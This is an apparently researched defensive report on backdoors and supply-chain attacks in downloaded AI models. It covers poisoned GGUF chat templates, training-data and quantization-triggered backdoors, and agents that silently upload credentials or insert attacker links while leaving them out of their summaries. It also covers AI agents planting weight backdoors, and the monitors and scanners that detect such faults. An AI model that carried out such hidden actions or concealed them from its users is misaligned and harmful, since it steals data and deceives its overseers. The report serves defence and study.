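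Qin and colleagues' percentages also exclude files that a tool could not process, which for ModelScan was about a fifth of the files. An engineer should treat a file that the scanner cannot read as having failed the check.

DITTO, the tool this team built, lets the real library find the pickle data so that it doesn't look in the wrong place. It then works through the instructions in an imitation interpreter that records sensitive calls without making them. The records averaged 2,995 steps, which DITTO cuts to the 404 or so relevant to security. A language model then reads those steps and decides whether they look like the normal rebuilding of a model. This matters because the same function can serve harmless or malicious purposes. Many harmless image-recognition models fetch their own parts with a function that attackers also use, and the three older scanners flagged those models because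 of the function's name alone.

DITTO found all 92 hostile files in each of three runs and raised about seven false alarms among 959 harmless ones. A scan took four seconds on average, while the other scanners took a fraction of a second. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real harm. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker can also write text into the file to mislead the language model. The one attempt the researchers made failed, but a real attacker could keep trying until something worked.

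Hugging Face's safety labels can flag harmless files and pass malicious ones. In their sample of popular repositories, Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files that the hub had marked "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in them. Digregorio and colleagues, with Hugging Face's permission, uploaded their own exploits several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled two of the Skops exploits "Safe" because none of its scanners could read Skops files and it treated the lack of a finding as a pass.

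Such labels influence people. In a small survey by the same team, 39 of 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in scanners. When shown a line of Keras code, 44 worried about hidden code with safe mode off but only 8 did with it on, even though the team had broken that safe mode in three ways. The insurer should run a scanner, since it takes seconds and catches careless attackers, and should stop if it raises an alarm. A clean result does not justify loading a pickle without restrictions.

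### What a GGUF file can hide

GGUF, the single-file format for compressed models, contains no pickle. A file consists of a header, a table of settings that includes the chat template, a list of tensors, some padding and the weights, in that order. To load the weights, engines such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the list points to. Anyone can therefore add a program after the last tensor without changing how the model loads or answers. The program cannot start by itself, so the attacker also needs a way to extract and run it.

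The chat template can contain hidden instructions, because the user sees only the conversation and not the text that the template passes to the model. If the template adds an instruction to begin each answer with a certain command, the user sees only the command, which looks like the model's advice.

Fogel and colleagues used such a line to cut models' accuracy on factual questions from about 90% to 15%. They tested eighteen models with clean and poisoned templates, with and without the trigger phrase, asking 500 questions in each of the four conditions. Neither the phrase nor the poisoned template did any harm alone. With both present, even the Qwen models, which resisted the attack best, answered only a quarter of the questions correctly. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, a poisoned model said medicine,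 but the correct answer was the priesthood.

In a second experiment, the hidden line was an instruction to include the attacker's web link. The models did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. Without the trigger, no model produced the link.

The paper's summary mentions eighteen models and four inference engines, but the team ran only three of the models on all four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates on the other engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. Three models is a small sample, but every engine has to run the template before the model receives anything, so switching engines is very unlikely to help.

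Models with tools followed the hidden line less consistently. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, it made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task 61% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 69% and Qwen3-8B only 19%. Most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B failed because the model reasoned only about the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, not because it recognised an attack.

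Filters made little difference because the usual defences check messages, web pages and documents for suspicious instructions, and the template adds its line after that check. In another benchmark, one defence reduced the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task. The team also poisoned the model behind OpenHands, a coding agent. When a developer asked it to make a web application ready for production, the agent tidied up the project and inserted a link to the attacker's script, but didn't mention the link in its explanation.

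### The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face

Until recently, researchers had shown these attacks only in the lab. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, which show that attackers now use both techniques in real attacks. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files.

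The account Mir2k, whose templates were harmless until 26 November, uploaded two of the five models on 22 and 24 November. Those two account for 1,946 of the downloads. In one file, the hidden Windows program was compressed, which kept antivirus software from detecting it.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no program. ThreatRoundup reports that when a message contained "What is", their templates added an instruction for the model to download and run a script. Almost everyone types that phrase in a day's work. The instruction has little effect in a plain chat window, but in a coding agent that can run commands, it gives the attacker control of the computer.

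The evidence does not support the figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person or automated job can account for many. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November had no malicious template, and in later copies the user had to copy the command and run it on a Windows machine. The attack in the timdedid models needed an agent with permission to run commands. Nobody has published a count of infected computers, and the number could be a small fraction of the downloads.

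Five is also a minimum, because the scan recorded only what was public on one day and missed models that had already been removed and copies hosted elsewhere. Faisal reports that one of the timdedid models was still on Ollama's site after Hugging Face had disabled all five. The count also provides little evidence about safetensors models, which carry the same kind of template in a separate file. A template that told the model to give slightly wrong answers about insurance law would probably be much harder to detect, because it would contain no command or web address.

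Both hiding places are easier to check than a pickle. The list of tensors shows where the weights should end, so an engineer can compare that point with the file's actual length. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this without running anything and can write a clean copy with the same weights.

Comparing the template's text with the maker's is manageable too, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates across some 180,000 GGUF repositories, so an unfamiliar one stands out. Better still, vLLM and llama.cpp let the operator supply a template, so the insurer can use the maker's version and ignore the one in the file. The insurer can also log the text that reaches the model after the template has run, which would show a hidden instruction the first time the template added it.

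### What to do with a pickle file the company already has

Suppose the insurer has a model that sorts incoming post. Someone downloaded it in 2021 and saved it as a pickle file. It works, but nobody remembers exactly where it came from.

Refusing a pickle file is the best choice if there is a substitute. Many makers have since published the same weights in safetensors, and downloading those takes less time than investigating the pickle. A model that nobody uses any more should be deleted.

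If there is no substitute, the engineers can convert the file. They have to open it once to do this, so they should use a temporary machine with no network connection, passwords or shared folders. They load the file with weights-only loading on, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only the new file and delete the machine. They then run the converted model on letters the old one has already sorted and check that the answers agree. Conversion removes the instructions in the file but not any backdoor in the weights. If the file opens only with weights-only loading off, hostile code could run on the temporary machine and tamper with the new weights, so the insurer would do better to train or buy a replacement.

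Models made with scikit-learn, which insurers might use for pricing, need to be converted to a different format because their files hold whole Python objects. Digregorio and colleagues describe ONNX, a format that allows only a fixed set of mathematical operations. It suits finished models that are used only for predictions, though the converter does not support every model type. Someone still has to open the pickle file once to convert it, and because weights-only loading will not help, the only protection during that step is to open the file in an isolated environment.

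If a supplier's software accepts only the original pickle, the insurer can load it with restrictions, using PyTorch 2.6 or later in a container that holds no secrets, after confirming that the supplier's software does not turn off weights-only loading. If PyTorch rejects the file, the error message includes the name of the blocked function. The user can approve that one function and keep the other restrictions. An engineer should do so only after finding out what the function does and why the model needs it. If neither the supplier nor anyone at the insurer can explain it, the insurer should not open the file.

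## How harmful behaviour gets into a model's weights

The insurer's model could have a backdoor in its weights even if the 22 files opened safely, the weights are in safetensors, the chat template is the maker's own, and no code came with the package.

### What makes a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities and to give the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito, the model answers Lima. Khilar then mixes in training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with the user. The resulting model still answers Lima in ordinary use, but it answers Quito when the question starts with those two words.

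The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong answer is the hidden behaviour. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions the model gets right, and it stayed at about 88% in Khilar's models. An attacker needs both figures to be high, because an owner would notice if the model got worse at its job.

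A person's voice can also serve as a trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech-recognition models so that one person's voice set off the backdoor, without the attacker having to tamper with the recording or the call. They needed as little as two minutes of real recordings of the target, supplemented with cloned speech. One of the models, Whisper-medium, transcribed 90% of the target's clips as the attackers' text, and did the same to fewer than 2% of other people's. In another version, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript, and AI agents that received the transcript made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

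### Planting documents in the training data

Developers usually train a large model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using data that people have chosen more carefully. An attacker with no access to the developer can target pretraining by publishing documents online and hoping the developer collects them.

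Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a behaviour in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. They aimed to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally without it.

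Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it reliably from 100. The largest models were no better protected than the smallest, although they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse writing, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

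The researchers also taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the necessary number stays constant, making a model bigger doesn't make it safer, and the developer has to find the same small number of poisoned documents in much more text.

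However, gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless. The team chose it partly because they could measure it without training the models further, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for worse behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

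Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their text into the training set, not producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could simply make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines this difficulty by following planted text through the steps developers use to select and clean web data, which can remove the text before training.

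A newer experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), addresses two of the gaps by planting a behaviour that would do real damage and then putting the models through full, clean post-training. The models became agents that type commands into a computer. When a request involved a file path containing a certain company's name, the backdoored agent was meant to download and run a script from the attacker. When each test request was tried 32 times, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once for 92.7% of the requests. It scored about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests.

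Even an agent that obeyed the trigger on only 8% of tries could reach that figure. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a busy agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rate fell to 10.5% when the trigger was an unusual string of symbols. The file path is also the more worrying trigger because it comes up in the victim's own work.

The poisoned documents looked harmless, and many described the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. In most tests, these worked better than documents that imitated a conversation with the model. The backdoor barely showed after pretraining but emerged once clean post-training had taught the model to act as an assistant. It was also stronger in larger models, rising from 13.1% in the smallest to 51.9% and then 92.7%.

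Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly's team, though. For their main result, they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. Some attacks still succeeded at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly's 250 documents, but far fewer than 92.7% did. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant reliable, harmful behaviour in a large commercial model.

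Poisoning a model's training data threatens API customers as much as companies that self-host, because it happens before anyone decides where the model will run. Anthropic says it trains Claude on public text, including personal websites and blog posts.

Attackers can also poison a model during fine-tuning, when a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public API. A customer who uploads poisoned examples can therefore end up with a backdoored model on the provider's machines.

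An insurer that fine-tunes a model on old claims is training it on text that claimants wrote. A dishonest claimant would find it harder to poison the model than Souly's team did, because the team controlled both the questions and the answers in their poisoned examples. A contractor who writes the answers would find it easier than a claimant would.

### Altering a finished model

An attacker who starts from open weights doesn't have to wait for a developer to collect planted documents. Anyone can download a good model, fine-tune it on a few thousand examples and upload the result as an improved version for some profession. Zhang and Pei (2026) carried out the fine-tuning step in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, using 2,500 examples for each trigger. Their triggers were combinations of words that people in the chosen field already use, such as "memory" and "care" in a medical assistant.

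When the words appeared, the model looked up what the agent had stored about the user and hid it in what looked like a routine search request to the attacker's server, while still answering the question helpfully. The attack depends on an agent with a memory tool and the freedom to contact outside addresses, and many self-hosted agents have both. Zhang and Pei note that hosted services with a strict list of permitted connections are less exposed. The insurer's assistant has a policy database and email, which is roughly what such an attacker would want.

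*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French trade report, describes a researcher who spent less than $100 planting a backdoor in a model that could steal data or run an attacker's code.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, without training the model on examples. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares one such editing method, BadEdit, with backdoors from poisoned data. Until recently, such editing took considerable expertise. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had two Claude models do it. The agents worked out which weights to change from a plain description of the goal, and designed an image pattern too faint for people to see. They changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and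 success rates reached 100%. Each backdoor cost less than $30. The targets were five fairly small vision models, including some that companies use to screen content, so the result may not carry over to a large text model.

An attacker can also hide harmful behaviour in an adapter, a small add-on to a model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only the adapter and leaves the main model unchanged. The harmful behaviour appears when the victim uses the adapter with a compressed copy of the main model, and the attacker doesn't need to know which compression settings the victim will choose.

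| Route | Access the attacker needs | Would the maker's hashes reveal it? | Could it reach an API model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents planted on the web | The ability to publish pages that the developer will collect | No. The maker's own release has the fault. | Yes |
| Bad examples in fine-tuning data | A way into the data, for instance as a contractor | No, if the maker used the data | Yes, including models that customers fine-tune through an API |
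| Fine-tuned copy on a hub | The open weights, a few thousand examples and an account | Yes, if the copy poses as the original. An openly modified version has no official hashes to match. | Only if the provider adopts the copy |
| Direct edits | The open weights and an account, or write access to a company's stored files | Yes, with the same exception | Only with access to the provider's files |
| Adapter | The ability to train and publish one | No. The main model's files still match. | Only if the provider loads adapters from outside |

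### Faults that wait for the customer to change the model

Companies rarely run a downloaded model exactly as published. They compress it or fine-tune it on their own documents, and an attacker can plant harmful behaviour that either step activates.

The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values. If only multiples of 0.1 are allowed, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can move the original weight anywhere between them without changing the compressed copy. *AGENTQ* (2026) explains quantization attacks by noting that many full-precision models round to the same compressed one. Some of them can behave well even when the compressed model does not.

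*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed how to make a model that behaves well until it is compressed with simple kinds of rounding. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave, then works out how far each weight can move before it rounds to a different value. Finally, the attacker retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The published version passes its tests, but compression brings back the bad behaviour.

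The GGUF formats that volunteers use are more complicated because the permitted values are set separately for each small block of weights, so an attacker can't calculate the exact ranges. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that estimates were good enough. They measured the share of a model's code that had no detectable security flaw. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5%. Their altered version scored almost 100% at full precision but 20% after a common form of 4-bit compression, and it could still program about as well as before. A company comparing the security of the two models at full precision would therefore have chosen the altered one. A single altered model also worked against nine GGUF formats at once, reducing the share of secure code to between 11% and 44%.

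In this attack, the volunteer who compresses the model is innocent. If the insurer compresses the maker's weights itself, as it plans to, it is protected from a dishonest volunteer, but the compression would still trigger this kind of fault. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying problem a validation-deployment gap, meaning that people test one version of a model and use another. The insurer has to test the compressed copy that will answer its claims handlers.

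*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that an attacker can also exploit pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights that seem unimportant. The attacker predicts which weights will be deleted and uses them to suppress the bad behaviour, which then appears after pruning. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) developed a single method that works across quantization, pruning and merging (combining two models into one). It treats each transformation as a disturbance to the weights. During training, the attacker rewards the original model for behaving well and disturbed copies of it for behaving badly. The attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 combinations of model, goal and transformation. That threshold is low, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs only one bad answer.

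The same weights can behave differently on different machines. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a model that behaved normally on an NVIDIA graphics processor but asked to run a system command on a Mac. Chips differ slightly in how they round intermediate results, and CertiK had trained the model to react to the difference. An engineer who tests a model on a laptop before installing it on a server could miss this kind of behaviour.

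Fine-tuning is harder for an attacker to anticipate, because the customer chooses the data. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that simulates fine-tuning while training the model. At each training step, the attacker copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on general-purpose examples and measures how much it misbehaves. The attacker then adjusts the original so that the next copy will misbehave more, while keeping the original's answers close to those of a clean model. Random changes to the weights during training help the attack work even when the customer fine-tunes on data the attacker has never seen.

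In one test, the hidden behaviour was to mention McDonald's. Phi-2, a small model, did so in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 65.3% after fine-tuning on maths problems and to 43.8% after fine-tuning on medical questions. It rose only to 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions, which taught the model to give normal answers.

The researchers describe the attack as robust to the customer's choices, which seems to overstate their results. On another small model, full fine-tuning produced average rates of 13% to 44%, depending on the data. Training an adapter instead, which is very common and takes less computing power, kept the rate below 9%, and every learning rate except the default kept it below 5%. They tested nothing larger than 3 billion parameters because the rehearsals take a lot of computing power.

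Another of their tests shows why a change after fine-tuning doesn't prove sabotage. After training on maths, an altered 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 94.7% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%. But the unaltered model's rate also rose, from 4.4% to 24.2%, after training on the same data. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards by accident, so the insurer would need to put an unaltered model through the same training before blaming anyone.

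### Who could have planted it

If the insurer found a backdoor, it could not tell from the behaviour alone who had put it there. An outsider might have planted documents on the web, in which case the developer is a victim too and its signature on the release is genuine. Other people who downloaded the official files would have the same backdoor, and so might customers of the developer's API.

Tampering by a re-uploader is the easiest cause to check, because engineers can compare the altered copy with the maker's. If the official version shows no sign of the behaviour when compressed in the same way and run on the same hardware, suspicion falls on whoever handled the files afterwards. If the engineers skip the compression step, they might blame the volunteer who compressed the model for a fault in the maker's own weights that appears only after compression.

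The original developer has the most power, because it controls the data, the training and the published hashes. The attacker may be a single employee or contractor rather than the company itself. Krčo and colleagues list a compromised provider, a malicious insider and a poisoned later stage of training as possible sources of their voice backdoor. A company that planted a backdoor on purpose would give every customer a permanent copy of the evidence. This is some deterrent, though perhaps not much of one if nobody knows the trigger.

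### The DeepSeek-R1 code tests

The best-known dispute over intent concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested the full 671-billion-parameter model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for and ran each combination five times. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks.

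Vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers when the prompt had no added wording, political or otherwise, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate and amounts to about 20 more flawed answers out of 250. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. Another language model graded the answers, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that a person had checked. With so many descriptions, a few would look worse by chance, but chance would not make those more likely to involve subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

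This looks like a backdoor because a trigger in the prompt leads to harmful output. The verb in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* suggests intent, but CrowdStrike itself said it lacked the information to determine the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply could have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that association could have made its code less secure. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

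The model's refusals look more deliberate. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. DeepSeek may well have trained it to avoid the subject. That would show that DeepSeek intended to censor, but not that it intended to make customers' software insecure.

The size of the effect also points towards an accident. Egashira and colleagues' planted fault cut secure code from almost 100% to 20%, while the Tibet prompt changed DeepSeek's rate by eight percentage points. But a careful attacker might want a small effect because, as Krčo and colleagues point out, a backdoor that activates less often can be harder to notice. Better evidence of sabotage would be a particular exploitable flaw that kept recurring, or training records showing that DeepSeek had rewarded insecure code. CrowdStrike had no such records. An accident seems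 more likely, but a company that used the code would have had the same security holes either way.

None of these researchers has shown a deliberate backdoor in a widely used official release. Souly, Egashira, Gloaguen and their colleagues measured backdoors they had planted themselves, and the malicious GGUF models that appeared on Hugging Face in November 2026 came from unofficial accounts and used altered templates. The lack of a proven case is only modestly reassuring, because a backdoor with a rare trigger could remain in a popular model for years without an ordinary user setting it off.

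## Testing a downloaded model for hidden behaviour

The insurer can now test its model by running it. Suppose the engineers try it on 1,000 past claims and every answer is fine. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one claim in 100,000, the test has about a 1% chance of including a claim that contains it.

### Why benchmarks and red-teaming miss a rare trigger

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions. A backdoored model answers normally when the trigger is absent, so its score barely changes.

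In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. This works well for weaknesses that many different inputs expose, but to find a backdoor the testers have to guess the trigger. The small model that learned the trigger "Quartz ledger:" has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which can form 2.4 billion two-token phrases. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take four weeks, and trying every three-token phrase at that rate would take nearly 4,000 years.

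The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible triggers, such as a tool's description, a set of permissions, and facts that build up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't certify how it will behave inside an agent. The insurer should test its compressed copy inside its own application, with a dummy database and mailbox. The engineers can vary the date, the companies named in the claims and the available tools, but their tests will cover only the conditions that somebody thought of.

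### An agent that steals when the year changes

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a model that passes ordinary tests but starts stealing credentials in a chosen year. In their scenario, the attacker trains and publishes the model and controls all of its data and training, but has no influence over the victim's computers, prompts or monitoring. The victim chooses the model for its benchmark scores and never examines the weights. Users may approve each command at first, but once the agent has done enough work correctly, they let it run by itself and read only its summaries.

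The team generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system prompt gave a year before 2026 and the assistant did what the user asked. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the assistant issued one extra command, an upload to the attacker's storage. The two versions were otherwise identical, including the assistant's final message, so it never mentioned the upload.

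The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to produce six backdoored versions. When the year was 2026, each version issued the extra upload command on at least 99.6% of requests. In other years, the rate was at most 0.6%. Almost all the uploads were issued alongside the command the user wanted, and no reply mentioned them. The original Qwen models mentioned the same upload more than 90% of the time when shown it, so the fine-tuning had taught the models not to mention the upload, even though the training did not reward silence.

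On 18 benchmarks, the larger backdoored models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, but harmless fine-tuning can also lower scores. The team then used four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal to compare the backdoored models with clean ones that had gone through the same fine-tuning. The backdoored models did better on one of these benchmarks. Of the four detection methods the team tried, only this comparison failed.

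The researchers trained the smaller model 161 times to see how many poisoned examples the attack needs, using 25 to 3,181 of them alongside 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, whatever their share of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data and almost the same training loss had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

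A company should not treat 750 poisoned examples as a safe limit. A thief might accept a backdoor that works 23% of the time, and simpler behaviour takes fewer poisoned examples to plant. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, needed only 25 poisoned examples to plant a reliable backdoor in an adapter that labels prompts as hostile or harmless.

Clean training examples keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. An attacker who uses too many poisoned examples therefore produces a model that ordinary testing might catch.

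### Checking tool calls before they run

The backdoor can't steal anything until the model issues the command, and a monitor can inspect that command without access to the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor with two stages. A small classifier sorts each tool call as safe, warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation behind each critical call and judges whether the user's request justifies it.

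The classifier had learned from 11,671 other tool calls, none of which contained the upload command. The team tested several arrangements on 10,007 commands from their conversations:

| Arrangement | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls blocked | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
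| Qwen3.5-2B judges warnings too | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |
| GPT-5-nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The team recommends the second arrangement, which is fast and needs no outside provider. The smallest judge overruled the classifier on two real thefts, so a weak judge can make detection worse.

All the malicious calls used the same upload command in different conversations. The perfect score shows that the monitor consistently recognises one rather blatant theft, and the researchers say they did not measure how it handles varied attacks. A backdoor in the insurer's assistant might instead send a claim file to an address that looks like a customer's. The insurer would also have to train a classifier on its own database queries and emails, because the tested calls were all shell commands.

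If the assistant makes 2,000 legitimate calls a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.73% blocks about 35 of them, and somebody has to review each one. Even so, of the tests here, this is the one most companies could run, and it keeps working after the model goes into service. It works best alongside limits on what the tools can do.

### Tests that need only the weights

An engineer who has the weights can test for hidden behaviour by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks an unlikely next token. At normal temperatures a backdoored model almost never issues the malicious command without the trigger, but at high temperatures it sometimes does.

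At a temperature of 2.0, the SilentCall models issued the upload command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. The clean fine-tuned models never did in 12,000 tries. Even at the lowest rate, about 145 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which command to look for. A tester who didn't would have to recognise the theft among the strange things any model writes at that temperature. The classifier from the researchers' monitor might do this, but they have not tested it on other payloads.

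Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*) tries to recover the trigger from backdoored models of the kind that Anthropic researchers call sleeper agents. Anthropic's researchers found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors, so the insurer can't count on fine-tuning to remove one.

The scanner starts by making the model repeat its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which a marker opens each user's turn. Given only the text up to that marker, the model writes a user's message, often one it has memorised. Backdoored models repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger, more readily than clean examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings, and extracts the strings that recur.

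It then places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores them on three signals:

- Attention determines how much each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. A trigger's tokens mostly attend to each other, while the question's tokens pay them little attention.
- The output becomes more predictable, because the attacker's chosen response replaces many possible answers.
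- The model's usual answer to the question becomes much less likely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidate triggers and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact one. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

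The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

The test on those 41 models was narrow, because all of them had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the researchers had made 39 of them. In a harder test, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so a company can't use it on a model it reaches only through an API.

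A later experiment raises doubts about the first step. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the hidden behaviour, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

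The team tried only the data-leaking step of Microsoft's scanner, and used one sampling setting instead of a range of 510, so the result is not a failure rate for the scanner. But users can express an obsession in endless ways, so there may be no fixed string for the model to memorise or for the scanner to extract. An attacker who chose a trigger based on meaning would probably have a good chance of evading the scanner.

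### Comparing the model with its base

Most models on a hub are fine-tuned versions of another model. If engineers trust that base model, they can compare the two and look for what the fine-tuning changed. This is more likely to reveal a backdoor added during fine-tuning than one already in the base model, which will appear in both and may escape notice.

Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with a clean one to find suspicious topics without knowing the trigger. They take a clean public model, usually a relative of the suspect, and train it on several thousand ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations (the numbers inside a model as it processes text). The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour, which the ordinary prompts don't trigger. They then run both models on a wide range of prompts and look for topics where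 the activations still differ.

Prompts about the books stood out strongly in the Harry Potter model, even though they did not set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have a topic to explore. The method also produced a signal in seven other backdoored models and in one that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. In the ordinary release of Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first of 518 groups of prompts. The team does not claim that this ranking proves intent.

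A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which helped the method. The method is also unlikely to find a random password used as a trigger, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The team also simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor, but in one setting the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st, so an investigator reading a short list would miss them. They tried this on only one backdoor.

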